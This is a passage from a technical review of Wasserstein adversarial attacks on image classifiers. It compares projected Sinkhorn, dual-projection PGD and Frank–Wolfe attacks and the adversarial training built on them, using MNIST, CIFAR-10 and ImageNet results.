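| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | PGD, uncorrected | PGD, corrected | Frank–Wolfe, uncorrected | Frank–Wolfe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 48.3 | 67.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
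| ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The largest change is on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where a third of the attack's apparent successes on the test set disappear. The ImageNet figures come from 100 photographs, so 9% means nine images. Uncorrected PGD fooled the network on all nine at $\varepsilon=0.001$. Increasing the budget fivefold reduced the number of images that survived the corrected attack only from nine to seven. An attack that kept pixels within range from the start would probably fool the network on some of those images too.

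Accuracy under a corrected attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst valid image, because the threat model allows every attacked image. Accuracy under an uncorrected attack isn't a bound in either direction. It may be too low because the attack uses forbidden images, or too high because the search misses valid images that would fool the classifier.

Correction can even lower the measured accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that Wu and colleagues trained against Frank–Wolfe attacks, accuracy under Frank–Wolfe at $\varepsilon=0.005$ was 63.9% without the correction and 62.6% with it. The correction only restricts which images an attack can use, so it cannot help the strongest possible attack. Frank–Wolfe must therefore have missed some effective images without the correction that it found with it.

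### When accuracy rises with the budget

The correction fails badly in one case. Wu and colleagues attacked the MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained against projected Sinkhorn, and got these accuracies, in per cent:

| Attack | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, uncorrected | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Frank–Wolfe, corrected | 4.8 | 21.6 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
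| PGD with dual projection, corrected | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under corrected Frank–Wolfe, accuracy rises from 4.8% to 39.6% as the budget grows. The classifier can't be more robust at a larger budget, because any image that fools it at radius 0.1 is also available to the attacker at radius 0.5, so the rise must come from the attack.

Wu and colleagues explain that a better solution without the pixel limit doesn't guarantee a good solution with the limit imposed. They call the correction and Frank–Wolfe incompatible on this classifier but don't identify why. Excess mass alone is an unlikely cause, since Frank–Wolfe exceeded the limit by less than PGD in the feasibility check. However, that check appears to have used the ordinary classifier.

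The same classifier's accuracy also rose under projected Sinkhorn with $\gamma=1/1500$, from 82.7% at a radius of 0.3 to 90.5% at 0.5. The likely cause is numerical problems rather than the correction, because this setting had already failed numerically on the ordinary classifier at radii of 0.4 and above.

A reader can often tighten such figures without running anything. Adversarial images that succeed at radius 0.1 remain valid at 0.5, so accuracy at 0.5 is at most 4.8%, and the PGD row lowers this bound to 0.6%. An evaluator with access to the images can tighten the bound further by counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack at the given radius and at all smaller ones.

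A row of accuracies that falls steadily can be just as misleading. On this classifier, accuracy under projected Sinkhorn with $\gamma=1/1000$ fell from 95.0% to 86.5% as the radius grew from 0.1 to 0.5, while accuracy under corrected PGD was at most 1.1% at any of those radii.

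## How classifiers without Wasserstein training fare

An ordinary image classifier has almost no resistance to a strong Wasserstein attack. It is less clear how much training against ℓp attacks helps, because the first tests of networks trained this way used projected Sinkhorn, which later work found to be weak.

### The first tests

Wong and colleagues enlarged the radius during each attack until the classifier erred or the attack reached its step limit. For each MNIST digit, the radius started at 0.3 and grew by 10% after every 10 PGD steps, for at most 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, it started at 0.001 and grew by 17% after every 10 steps, for at most 400 steps. The radius could therefore reach about 2 on MNIST and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. The attack could move mass only within a 5×5 window.

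Accuracy at a given radius here means the share of images that the attack had not yet broken when it reached that radius. This share cannot rise as the radius grows, whereas accuracies from separate runs at each radius can. The number of attack steps behind each figure varies. On MNIST, the attack had taken about 60 steps by a radius of 0.5 and 130 by a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, it had taken about 150 by 0.01 and 300 by 0.1. The MNIST test started at a radius of 0.3, so it did not measure accuracy at smaller radii.

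The standard MNIST classifier, a small network with two convolutional layers, has a clean accuracy of 98.9%. The attack succeeded 50% of the time at a radius of 0.5 and 94% of the time at a radius of 1.

Wong and colleagues also tested a classifier that binarises its input, rounding every pixel to black or white. Binarising is a strong defence against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, because most pixels are close to 0 or 1 and a change of 0.3 does not push them past the 0.5 threshold. Against the Wasserstein attack, the binarised classifier did only marginally better than the standard one. Transport can concentrate its changes in a few pixels. Moving 0.51 units from a white pixel to a black neighbour flips both pixels and uses 0.51 units of the budget. For a digit with a mass of 100, a radius of 0.1 allows 19 such pairs.

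On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 94.7%. The attack fooled it on a quarter of the photographs at a radius of 0.01, and failed on only 3% at 0.1. The changes looked small. In the ten examples they print, no pixel changes by more than 0.165, even when the changes to its three colour values are added up.

MNIST classifiers appear far more robust than CIFAR-10 classifiers mostly because the radius is measured relative to an image's total brightness. A radius of 0.5 allows an attack to move 50 units of brightness by one pixel in a digit with a total brightness of 100, while a radius of 0.01 allows it to move 15 units in a mid-grey photograph. The radii differ by a factor of 50, but the amounts of brightness moved differ by a factor of only about three.

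### Networks certified against ℓ∞ changes

The same study includes two networks that Wong and others (2018) had trained to be provably robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network has a clean accuracy of 98.2%. The attack needed a much larger radius to reach the same success rate on this network as on the standard classifier, but it eventually reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell only from 66% on clean images to 61% at a radius of 0.1, where the ResNet-18's had fallen to 3%.

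Wong and colleagues concluded that ℓ∞ robustness carries over remarkably well to Wasserstein attacks on CIFAR-10. That conclusion depends on their attack being strong. The 3% for the ResNet-18 still stands as an upper bound, but a better attack may show that the 61% is far too high. That happened to the CIFAR-10 classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained against their own attack. The improved attack of Hu and colleagues broke it at radii where the original had barely lowered its accuracy.

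The type of perturbation is another reason for doubt. Projected Sinkhorn spreads small changes over many pixels, which is what ℓ∞ training prepares a network for. An exact attack instead makes large changes to a few pixels. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Maini and colleagues mislabelled nearly every image under ℓ1 attacks, which also concentrate their changes on a few pixels.

The ℓ∞ certificate itself gives almost no protection against Wasserstein attacks. No pixel can change by more than the total mass moved, so the certificate covers a Wasserstein ball only if the whole budget is at most 2/255 (0.0078) units of brightness. For a mid-grey photograph, this corresponds to a radius of 0.000005, about 20,000 times smaller than the radius in the test.

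The two CIFAR-10 networks differ in more than their training. The certified one is a smaller residual network with four blocks, and it mislabels a third of the photographs before any attack. The gap between 61% and 3% therefore reflects differences in size and clean accuracy as well as training. There seems to be no published test of the certified network under an exact attack.

### The same standard networks under exact attacks

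Wu and colleagues attacked the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Wong and colleagues at fixed radii. For ImageNet, they attacked a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network that comes pretrained with PyTorch. For projected Sinkhorn, the table gives results for their strongest setting of $\gamma$ that ran without numerical failure at each radius. All accuracies are percentages.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn | PGD with dual projection | Frank–Wolfe | Source |
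|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.9 | 0.2 | 82.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | Wu and colleagues |
| MNIST, standard | 98.9 | 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| MNIST, standard | 98.9 | 0.5 | 50 | – | – | Wong and colleagues |
| MNIST, standard | 98.9 | 1 | 6 | – | – | Wong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.8 | 0.005 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.8 | 0.01 | 75 | – | – | Wong and colleagues |
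| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.8 | 0.1 | 3 | – | – | Wong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-certified | 66.3 | 0.1 | 61 | – | – | Wong and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 0.005 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Wu and colleagues |

Each row reports the three attacks on the same network at the same radius, so their figures can be compared directly. However, the comparison favours projected Sinkhorn, because Wu and colleagues corrected only the images from dual projection and Frank–Wolfe for pixel range.

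The rows for one dataset can also be compared across the two papers, because both use the same standard networks, the same transport cost, the same window and the same definition of the radius. The growing radius makes little difference. With the original $\gamma$ of 1/3000, Wu and colleagues measured 85.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, and accuracy was falling by about 1.9 points for each additional 0.001. Extending that line to 0.01 gives 76%, and Wong and colleagues found 75%. (The 65.6% in the table is lower than both because it comes from a smaller $\gamma$.)

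Projected Sinkhorn needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 3%, while dual projection needed 0.005, a twentieth of that. On MNIST, dual projection needed about a quarter of the radius. Projected Sinkhorn left 6% accuracy at a radius of 1, while dual projection left 13.3% at 0.2 and 1.4% at 0.3. The 2019 paper's claim that standard classifiers are vulnerable therefore holds, but they are much more vulnerable than its radii suggest.

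Most of the damage on CIFAR-10 happens at even smaller radii. The attack with dual projection cuts accuracy to 30.3% at a radius of 0.001, fooling the network on two thirds of the photographs it had labelled correctly, and to 10.5% at 0.002. In a mid-grey photograph, a radius of 0.001 lets the attack move 1.5 units of brightness, enough to empty three of the 3,072 values into their neighbours.

Accuracies at the same radius are not comparable across datasets. A radius of 0.005 allows 7.7 units of movement in a mid-grey CIFAR-10 photograph and 376 in an ImageNet photograph, where one pixel is also a much smaller part of the picture. The ImageNet figures are also less precise because they come from only 100 photographs. Seven were still classified correctly under attack, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 3% to 14%. The figures also do not show the smallest radius that would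 be enough for an effective attack, since the smallest one tested reduced accuracy nearly as much as the largest.

### Networks trained against ℓp attacks

The main test of ℓp-trained networks against a Wasserstein attack with exact projection is in an appendix to *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), which studies how well networks withstand attacks not used in training. The appendix tests four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, two trained against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5 and two against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. In each pair, one network was also trained with a penalty on the largest difference between its outputs for any two images in the training ball. The Wasserstein attack was PGD with dual projection.

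| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the training attack | Also under Wasserstein, 0.007 | Also under Wasserstein, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 29.5 | 20.9 |

An image counts as correct in the last two columns only if the network labels it correctly under both the ℓp attack and the Wasserstein attack. Accuracy under the Wasserstein attack alone is therefore at least as high as the figures in the table. For the plain ℓ2 network at 0.01 it could be anywhere from 31.8% to 53.6%, because the network labels 21.8% of the images correctly without an attack but not under the ℓ2 attack, and it may label some of these correctly under the Wasserstein attack.

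Even the lower ends of these ranges are well above the 3.4% accuracy that a standard ResNet-18 keeps at half the radius. So some ℓp robustness carries over, and here the evidence comes from a strong attack. The comparison is inexact because the two papers may have used different numbers of steps, and the 2022 appendix does not mention a correction for pixel range. Without one, the attack could use images with pixel values outside the allowed range, and the networks would be somewhat more robust than the table indicates.

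The drop in accuracy is still large. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the plain ℓ2 network correctly classified 48% of the images that had survived the ℓ2 attack, and the plain ℓ∞ network correctly classified 35% of those that had survived the ℓ∞ attack.

A mid-grey photograph shows why ℓ2 training might help more than ℓ∞ training. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the attacker can move 15.4 units of pixel mass. One option is to raise half the values by 0.01 and lower the other half by 0.01. This change is well inside the ℓ∞ training ball and, with an ℓ2 length of 0.55, only just outside the ℓ2 ball. The attacker can instead empty 30 values into 30 neighbours. Each of those values then changes by 0.5, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ training radius, and the ℓ2 length is 3.9, nearly eight times the ℓ2 training radius. The ℓ2 ball does contain changes of 0.5 to a single value, so ℓ2 training includes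 at least some concentrated changes, while ℓ∞ training includes none.

One figure in the table looks wrong. The accuracy of the ℓ2 network with the penalty falls by only 0.7 points between the two radii, while the other three networks lose 9 to 14 points. The attack may have failed on that network at the larger radius, or the table may contain a misprint. The penalty's 16-point gain at 0.01 is therefore unreliable, although its smaller gains elsewhere in the table are consistent.

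The same paper describes a training method by Jin and Rinard (2020) that generates no adversarial examples. It adds random noise to one copy of each image, subtracts the same noise from a second copy, and penalises the network when the two copies activate different units or produce different outputs. Jin and Rinard reported robustness to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and Wasserstein attacks, but the strength of the Wasserstein result depends on which attack they used.

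The only ImageNet evidence is one photograph from Hu and colleagues, which their attack altered so that an ℓ2-robust network misclassified it. They give no accuracy for that network.

### A looser attack on standard networks

Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* reports even lower accuracies for standard classifiers under attack. Accuracy falls from 98.9% to 1.7% on MNIST, from 94.8% to 0% on CIFAR-10, from 90.1% to 0% on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), and from 61.6% to 3.35% for a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

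These numbers do not belong in the first table because the attack uses unbalanced optimal transport, which penalises a mismatch between the mass that leaves and the mass that arrives instead of forbidding it. The attacked image can therefore be brighter or darker overall than the original, which the corrected Wasserstein ball does not allow. Subramanyam says the resulting distance is not comparable with those of Wong and colleagues or Hu and colleagues.

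The printed algorithm also has a sign error. Setting the derivative in the paper to zero gives the gradient-step image minus a positive term, but the update formula adds this term. If the code does the same, the projection brightens every pixel instead of pulling the image back.

A second table appears to compare the new attack with those of Wong and colleagues (0.0%) and Hu and colleagues (4.66%) on a standard MNIST classifier. The first table gives the same figures for the new attack on the networks those two groups had trained, so they are probably not results for the older attacks.

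One of Subramanyam's experiments does use an established attack, that of Hu and colleagues. The attack reduced a standard MNIST classifier's accuracy to about 0% within a distance of 0.5, which fits the results of Wu and colleagues.

### What later benchmarks measure

Since 2020, researchers have built several suites of varied attacks to check whether robustness extends beyond one norm, but these suites usually omit Wasserstein attacks. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) tests networks on elastic distortion, JPEG artefacts, fog, snow, blur, colour shifts and other changes. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences at 20 strengths on each of nine types of attack, including colour shifts, small spatial distortions, JPEG and elastic attacks, and attacks within a limit on perceptual distance. None of the attacks named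 here limits the movement of pixel mass.

The closest attack in such suites is StAdv, which uses a flow field to shift pixel positions slightly, but it can rank networks differently from a Wasserstein attack. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, the plain ℓ∞ network did better than the plain ℓ2 network under StAdv (4.4% against 0.8%) but worse under the Wasserstein attack (16.6% against 31.8%). Both comparisons count only images that the network also classifies correctly under its training attack. A good rank on a benchmark with spatial attacks is therefore weak evidence of Wasserstein robustness.

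Several recent papers list accuracies of well-known robust networks under "Wasserstein" attacks, but their Wasserstein ball is around the whole dataset rather than each image. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* reports that a CIFAR-100 network with 73.9% clean accuracy keeps 39.4% under one attack when every image has its own ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. If the limit applies only to the average change over the dataset, accuracy falls to 1.9%. Neither number measures robustness to moving brightness between pixels.

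The evidence on pixel-mass attacks against classifiers without Wasserstein training dates mostly from 2019 to 2022, and nearly all of it concerns convolutional networks. There appear to be no published tests on vision transformers. The ℓp-trained networks in the 2022 test are also much less robust than today's best. The plain ℓ∞ network has 47.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, while the strongest CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 compilation has 75.3% at the same radius. The stronger network's accuracy under dual projection is unknown.

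All the attacks in this section also use the gradients of the network under attack. An attacker without access to these gradients would have to estimate them from the network's outputs, or find adversarial images on a substitute network that also fool the target. None of these experiments measures how often such attacks succeed. Exact Wasserstein perturbations change only a few pixels, chosen using one network's gradient, so they might transfer less well than the broader changes of an ℓ∞ attack, but this is a guess.

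## Adversarial training against Wasserstein attacks

Training against ℓp attacks gives a classifier some protection against Wasserstein attacks. To get more, three groups trained directly on Wasserstein attacks in 2019 and 2020. Each used a different attack, and the results depended far more on the quality of the attack than on its radius.

### The 2019 recipe

Wong and colleagues attacked every training image with up to 50 steps of PGD with projected Sinkhorn, increasing the radius until the network misclassified the image or the steps ran out. Wu and colleagues report that the radius ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10. These ranges are consistent with ten stages of five steps each, with the radius growing by 40% per stage on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10.

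Wong and colleagues let the radius grow during the attack so that they would not have to pick a single ε. The usual radius for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, but the Wasserstein ball was new and nobody knew which radii a network could learn to resist. A growing radius also adapts to each image, because images that are misclassified at a small radius give less perturbed training examples than images that are misclassified only at a larger one.

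A weakness of the scheme is that it relies on the attack to find the radius at which an image is misclassified. A weak attack finds a radius that is much too large, so the nominal radius of a training example is a poor measure of its actual distance from the original.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network kept 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, where the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 3%. Its clean accuracy was 80.7%, 14 points below the ordinary network's. The released network has 81.7% clean accuracy, so it may come from a slightly different run. The loss of under five points to the attack is suspiciously small, since the average defended network in Bunzel's compilation loses 34 points under ℓ∞ attacks of the usual size.

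The training was also slow. With 50 attack steps, the projections alone take 4.2 to 5.6 hours for each pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, unless the attack stops early on many images.

### The released networks under stronger attacks

Wong and colleagues published their trained networks, so others could attack them. The table shows the accuracies, in percent, that Wu and colleagues measured on those networks, on the ordinary ones, and on networks they trained themselves with Frank–Wolfe attacks. Projected Sinkhorn uses the original γ.

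| Network | Clean accuracy | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn | PGD with dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.9 | 0.1 | 96.5 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| | | 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 0.1 | 95.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| | | 0.5 | 86.5 | 0.6 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 95.8 | 0.1 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| | | 0.5 | 90.5 | 59.7 | 66.8 |
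| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 0.001 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| | | 0.005 | 85.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 0.001 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| | | 0.005 | 81.5 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 82.6 | 0.001 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| | | 0.005 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 62.6 |

The MNIST network from 2019 scores 95.0% at a radius of 0.1 under the attack it was trained on and 1.1% under exact projection. The ordinary network keeps 63.4% under exact projection at that radius, so the training made the classifier much easier to fool. (The 39.6% under Frank–Wolfe at 0.5 is an artefact of the pixel-range correction.)

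The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps about 41% accuracy at a radius of 0.005, where the ordinary network keeps about 3%. But any adversarial image within radius 0.005 is also within radius 0.1, so the trained network's true accuracy at 0.1 is at most 41.2%, not 76%.

Hu and colleagues' attack takes a longer ℓ2 step but keeps the entropic projection. It left the MNIST network trained against projected Sinkhorn with 39% accuracy at a radius of 0.128, whereas an attack with exact projection reduced accuracy to 1.1% at the smaller radius of 0.1. The two attacks are about equally strong on an ordinary MNIST network. An attack that keeps the entropic projection can therefore greatly overstate the robustness of a network trained against projected Sinkhorn, even with a good gradient step.

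### Overfitting to a weak attack

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images the attack produces. If the attack reaches only part of the ball, training does not constrain the network's behaviour on the rest. Wu and colleagues concluded that the 2019 MNIST network had overfitted to projected Sinkhorn in this way.

Projected Sinkhorn makes this likely, because its images are mostly slight blurs that stay close to the originals. A network trained only on those images has never been trained on one with a white dot in place of a black pixel.

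Hu and colleagues compared the problem to catastrophic overfitting in training with the fast gradient sign method, where the network becomes very good at resisting the single-step attack but loses its robustness to PGD. The comparison seems apt, since in both cases the training attack uses a shortcut that the network learns to exploit.

Dual projection uses gradients from the same network and succeeds on almost every image, so the network's resistance to the other attack doesn't seem to come from gradients that have become useless for finding harmful images.

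None of this explains why the MNIST network ended up worse than an untrained one while the CIFAR-10 network improved. The MNIST network may have learned to undo blur by reacting strongly to small differences between neighbouring pixels, which would make a concentrated change more damaging. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Training with Frank–Wolfe

Wu and colleagues trained their networks on Frank–Wolfe attacks with a fixed radius instead of a growing one. They used a radius of 0.3 and 40 attack steps per image on MNIST, and a radius of 0.005 and at most 30 steps per image on CIFAR-10.

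Their MNIST network keeps 59.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, well beyond its training radius, while the 2019 network keeps 0.6%. Their CIFAR-10 network keeps 56.8% at a radius of 0.005, compared with 41.2% for the 2019 network. Clean accuracy is 3 points lower than that of the ordinary networks on MNIST and 12 points lower on CIFAR-10.

The 2019 CIFAR-10 training used radii of up to 0.38, 76 times the radius used in the Frank–Wolfe training, but its network is 15 percentage points less accurate against attacks of radius 0.005. The two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so the Frank–Wolfe network is more robust at that radius without losing much clean accuracy.

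Networks trained on Frank–Wolfe are also at least as robust to the older projected Sinkhorn attack as networks trained on that attack. On MNIST at radius 0.5, the Frank–Wolfe network has 90.5% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn, compared with 86.5% for the network trained on projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10 the two are level.

The headline figures may be a little high, for two reasons. Wu and colleagues describe them as accuracy against all three attacks, but each is the lowest of three separate accuracies. An image that survives one attack may fall to another, so the share that survives all three could be smaller. The networks may also have overfitted mildly to Frank–Wolfe. On these networks at the largest radii, PGD with dual projection beats Frank–Wolfe by 6 to 7 points, but on ordinary networks it never leads by more than about 4. Testing with an attack that wasn't used in training matters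 here too, but there is no Wasserstein counterpart to AutoAttack.

Wu and colleagues also tried training on MNIST at radii of 0.4 and 0.5, but the training collapsed, and they give no cause. Adversarial training often fails when the attack fools the network on nearly every image from the first pass onwards, and the network learns to give every image the same output. This explanation is plausible because the exact attack at 0.4 reduces an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 0.1%, but at 0.3, where training worked, accuracy is almost as low, at 1.4%. Starting with a small radius and enlarging it during training might help, but they don't report trying this.

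### Retraining with the improved Sinkhorn attack

Hu and colleagues trained on their own attack, which combines the constrained Sinkhorn projection with the long ℓ2 step. They trained for 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, and stopped each projection early to save time. The radius grew exponentially from 0.1 to 10.

The unit of that radius is unclear. If it is transport cost per unit of mass, a 5×5 window makes all radii above 2.83 equivalent. If it is multiplied by the number of pixels, as in their tests, a radius of 10 amounts to 0.013 on MNIST, far below the radii at which the trained network still does well.

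The next table compares the 2019 networks with the retrained ones under the new attack. Radii are multiplied by the number of pixels, so a listed radius of 100 on MNIST is 0.128 before scaling.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 100 | Accuracy at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 | 97.3 | 39 | 8 |
| MNIST, retrained | 92.8 | 81 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | 81.7 | 20 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 84.4 | 52 | 43 |

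The retrained networks do much better than the older ones under this attack, but worse in other respects. At large radii, the 2019 networks do better under the original weak attack, and Hu and colleagues could not close the gap by using larger networks. They attribute this to overfitting in the older networks, which is reasonable, since resisting a broken attack isn't worth much. The loss of clean accuracy on MNIST is more serious, as the retrained network misclassifies 7.2% of unaltered digits, compared with 2.7% for the 2019 network.

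On MNIST, the Frank–Wolfe network also looks better than the retrained network. It keeps 59.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 under exact projection, and its clean accuracy is 3 points higher. The retrained network keeps 41% at a radius of 0.51 under its own training attack, and probably less under exact projection, given how much the entropic attack overstated the robustness of the 2019 network.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 43% at a radius of 200 and still 43% at 400, 800 and 1,600. An eightfold increase in budget should help the attacker, and the same attack cut the 2019 network's accuracy to 1% by a radius of 500. The attack therefore probably stops working on the remaining images, for numerical reasons or because the gradients no longer help. Subramanyam reduced the accuracy of the network that scored 43% to 0.0% with an attack based on unbalanced transport, but that attack can change an image's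 total brightness, so it doesn't settle the question. An attack using dual projection would settle it, but there appears to be no published test of one on this network.

### Shifts, rotations and blurs

Small shifts and rotations were part of the original motivation for the Wasserstein ball, so Hu and colleagues tested whether Wasserstein training helps with them. They applied fixed shifts, rotations and Gaussian blurs to the test images, with no attacker choosing among them. They then compared the ordinary networks with the retrained ones, and also measured the average Wasserstein distance each change causes.

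| Change | MNIST distance | MNIST ordinary | MNIST retrained | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 ordinary | CIFAR-10 retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 5% of width | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
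| Rotation by 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3-pixel kernel | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 5-pixel kernel | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, 7-pixel kernel | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

The retrained network is clearly better only on blurred CIFAR-10 images, where it improves from 35.1% to 69.5% for the smallest kernel. It also gains 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20°, but it is worse in nearly every other row.

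Part of the reason is that ordinary networks already cope with most of these changes. A network with 94.5% accuracy on shifted photographs has little to gain from robust training, which lowers accuracy by 10 points across all images. The ordinary network falls below 65% in six cases, and the retrained network does better in five of them, though by only one point for the largest MNIST shift. The retrained CIFAR-10 network also loses accuracy more slowly under rotation. At 10° it has lost 3 points and the ordinary network 8, but the retrained network starts so far behind that it only overtakes the ordinary one at 20°.

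The changes are also far larger than the radii that anyone has trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand. The smallest CIFAR-10 distance in the table is 0.8, and the Frank–Wolfe network keeps 56.8% accuracy at 0.005, a radius 160 times smaller. The measured CIFAR-10 distances are probably rough. Hu and colleagues also report ℓ2 distances of up to 82.6, but two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can't be more than 55.4 apart, so they must have rescaled the pixel values first. Blurring a photograph also moves little net brightness except at edges, so 0.8 looks high. Even so, a one-pixel shift has a distance of about 1 however it is calculated, which is still far above 0.005.

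MNIST is a better test because the distances and the training radii overlap. The three-pixel blur has a distance of 0.3, well within the range where the retrained network is substantially robust. Yet the retrained network scores 88.0% on these blurred digits, while the ordinary network scores 98.6%. The retrained network's accuracy on the worst image in a ball is only a lower bound on its accuracy on a particular image in that ball, and here the bound is far below the ordinary network's 98.6%.

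The 5×5 window also limits which perturbations can appear in training, because it allows movement of at most two pixels in each direction. A 5% shift is 1.4 pixels on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, which fits, but a 10% shift is 2.8 or 3.2 pixels, which does not. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 5° moves its corners by 1.9 pixels, which fits, but rotating it by 10° moves them by 3.8 pixels, which does not. The training attack therefore could not have produced most of the shifts and rotations in the table at any radius.

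It is unclear why blur on CIFAR-10 is the exception. The entropy term in the Sinkhorn projection blurs images, so the retrained network may have been trained on many slightly blurred photographs. If so, a network trained with Frank–Wolfe, whose entropy term does not blur, should improve less on blurred images. Wu and colleagues did not test their network on blurred images. The explanation also has to account for MNIST, where the same training made blurred digits harder to classify.

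One of the two ways forward that Hu and colleagues suggest is to train at larger radii until the ball contains real shifts and rotations. This may not be possible. In the projection test by Wu and colleagues, the ball of radius 1 around one random noise image contained a second, unrelated noise image. Photographs are smoother than noise, but a ball that wide may well contain images whose true label differs from the original's, and no classifier can be both correct on all of them and robust across the ball.

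They also suggest favouring smooth movement of mass, either by limiting its variance or by blurring the gradient. Blurring the gradient would be much easier to build into training, but nobody seems to have published results for either method.

### Training methods since 2020

Subramanyam trained networks on the unbalanced-transport attack, with 20 attack steps per image on MNIST. The MNIST network has 98.0% clean accuracy. Under Hu and colleagues' attack, it is more accurate than a network trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and the gap grows with distance.

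It also does surprisingly well under a range of ℓp attacks of size up to 0.3. It scores 85.7% under AutoAttack, where the 2019 network scores 0.00% and the one that Hu and colleagues retrained scores 0.08%. Subramanyam attributes this to the strength of the training attack. A simpler explanation is that the training images may look much like those of an ordinary ℓ∞ attack. Each step of the training attack begins with a sign step of 0.02, twenty of which can change a pixel by 0.4, and the projection afterwards is loose.

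On Tiny ImageNet, Subramanyam trained with only two attack steps per image and a loss that gives 90% of its weight to clean images. Accuracy under the new attack rose from 3.35% to 25.15%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This appears to be the largest dataset used to train a classifier against an attack that moves pixel mass. The 25.15% can't be compared directly with Wu and colleagues' results, because the new attack has looser constraints.

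The results on shifts and rotations were again poor. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network beat Subramanyam's adversarially trained one in eleven of twelve comparisons. The same experiment included the two older MNIST networks, and the 2019 network beat Hu and colleagues' retrained one in five of six cases.

Wang and colleagues use a distance that compares small patches of images instead of their pixel mass. They trained networks on the output of their image generator, using ten ImageNet classes and two architectures, and tested them against the Frank–Wolfe attack. Ordinarily trained networks had 0% accuracy under the attack.

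| Training | Inception-v3, clean | Inception-v3, Frank–Wolfe | ResNet-101, clean | ResNet-101, Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ℓp attacks with PGD | 70.6 | 53.2 | 69.2 | 54.4 |
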